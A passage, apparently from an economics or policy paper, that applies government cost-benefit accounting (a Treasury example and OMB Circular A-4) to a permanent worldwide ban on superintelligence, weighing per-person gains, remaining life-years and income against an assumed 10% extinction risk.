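| Permanent worldwide ban | −39.0 (−69.7 to −8.0) | Lasting loss of new medicine and knowledge | Permanent inspections | People with illnesses that only superintelligence could cure lose most |

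At $40,000 of consumption a year, the +1.9 comes to about $75,000 per American, or $25 trillion in total. Printing that figure without its range would badly mislead a minister. The benefit-cost ratio is 1.1, compared with 1.8 for the pollutant ban in the Treasury's example.

Analyses usually give the last column too little space. A person with 70 years left should accept the worldwide ban if it removes at least 2.1 points of risk. Counting only their own interests, someone with less than about 23 years left loses from the ban even if it removes all ten points. The required cut in risk also depends on income. With the same utility function, a person who consumes half the American average needs a cut of 6.1 points to gain from the ban, and one who consumes twice the average needs 2.7. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off therefore favors an earlier launch.

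The Treasury's example also shows that officials need not choose the option with the highest expected value. They reject one worth £60 million because it is riskier than one worth £55 million. They could not apply that reasoning as easily to a superintelligence ban, because business as usual is the option with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

An American agency would summarize its results in an accounting statement, for which Circular A-4 gives guidance (OMB, 2003). The law behind these statements, quoted in OMB's (2003) draft report on federal regulation, requires costs and benefits to be reported "to the extent feasible", including effects that nobody can quantify. It also requires OMB to report how regulation affects wages, small businesses and economic growth. The agency should report the forgone boom under growth as a description of the cost already in the main total, because adding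 it again would count the loss twice.
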